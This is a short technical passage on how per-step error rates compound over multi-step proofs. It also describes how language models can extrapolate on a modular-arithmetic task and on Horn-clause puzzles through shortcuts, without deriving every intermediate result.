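This formula holds even if the errors are not independent. If $h_k$ is always 1%, the formula gives the earlier figure of 82% for 20 steps. If the error rate is 1% for the first ten steps and 5% for the next ten, only 54% of runs succeed. An average error rate measured on short proofs can therefore be too low for long ones.

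Models can also succeed on longer problems without computing every intermediate result. In one task, each operation multiplies the current number by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the multiplier is 10, then 1 and 6 both lead to 11, so the model doesn't need to know which of them it had. Liang and colleagues found models that extrapolated on this task even though most of the earlier results were hard to read from their vectors. Horn puzzles allow similar shortcuts. If no fact or rule establishes the query f, the answer is "false", and a model can be right without deriving any of the other propositions that follow.
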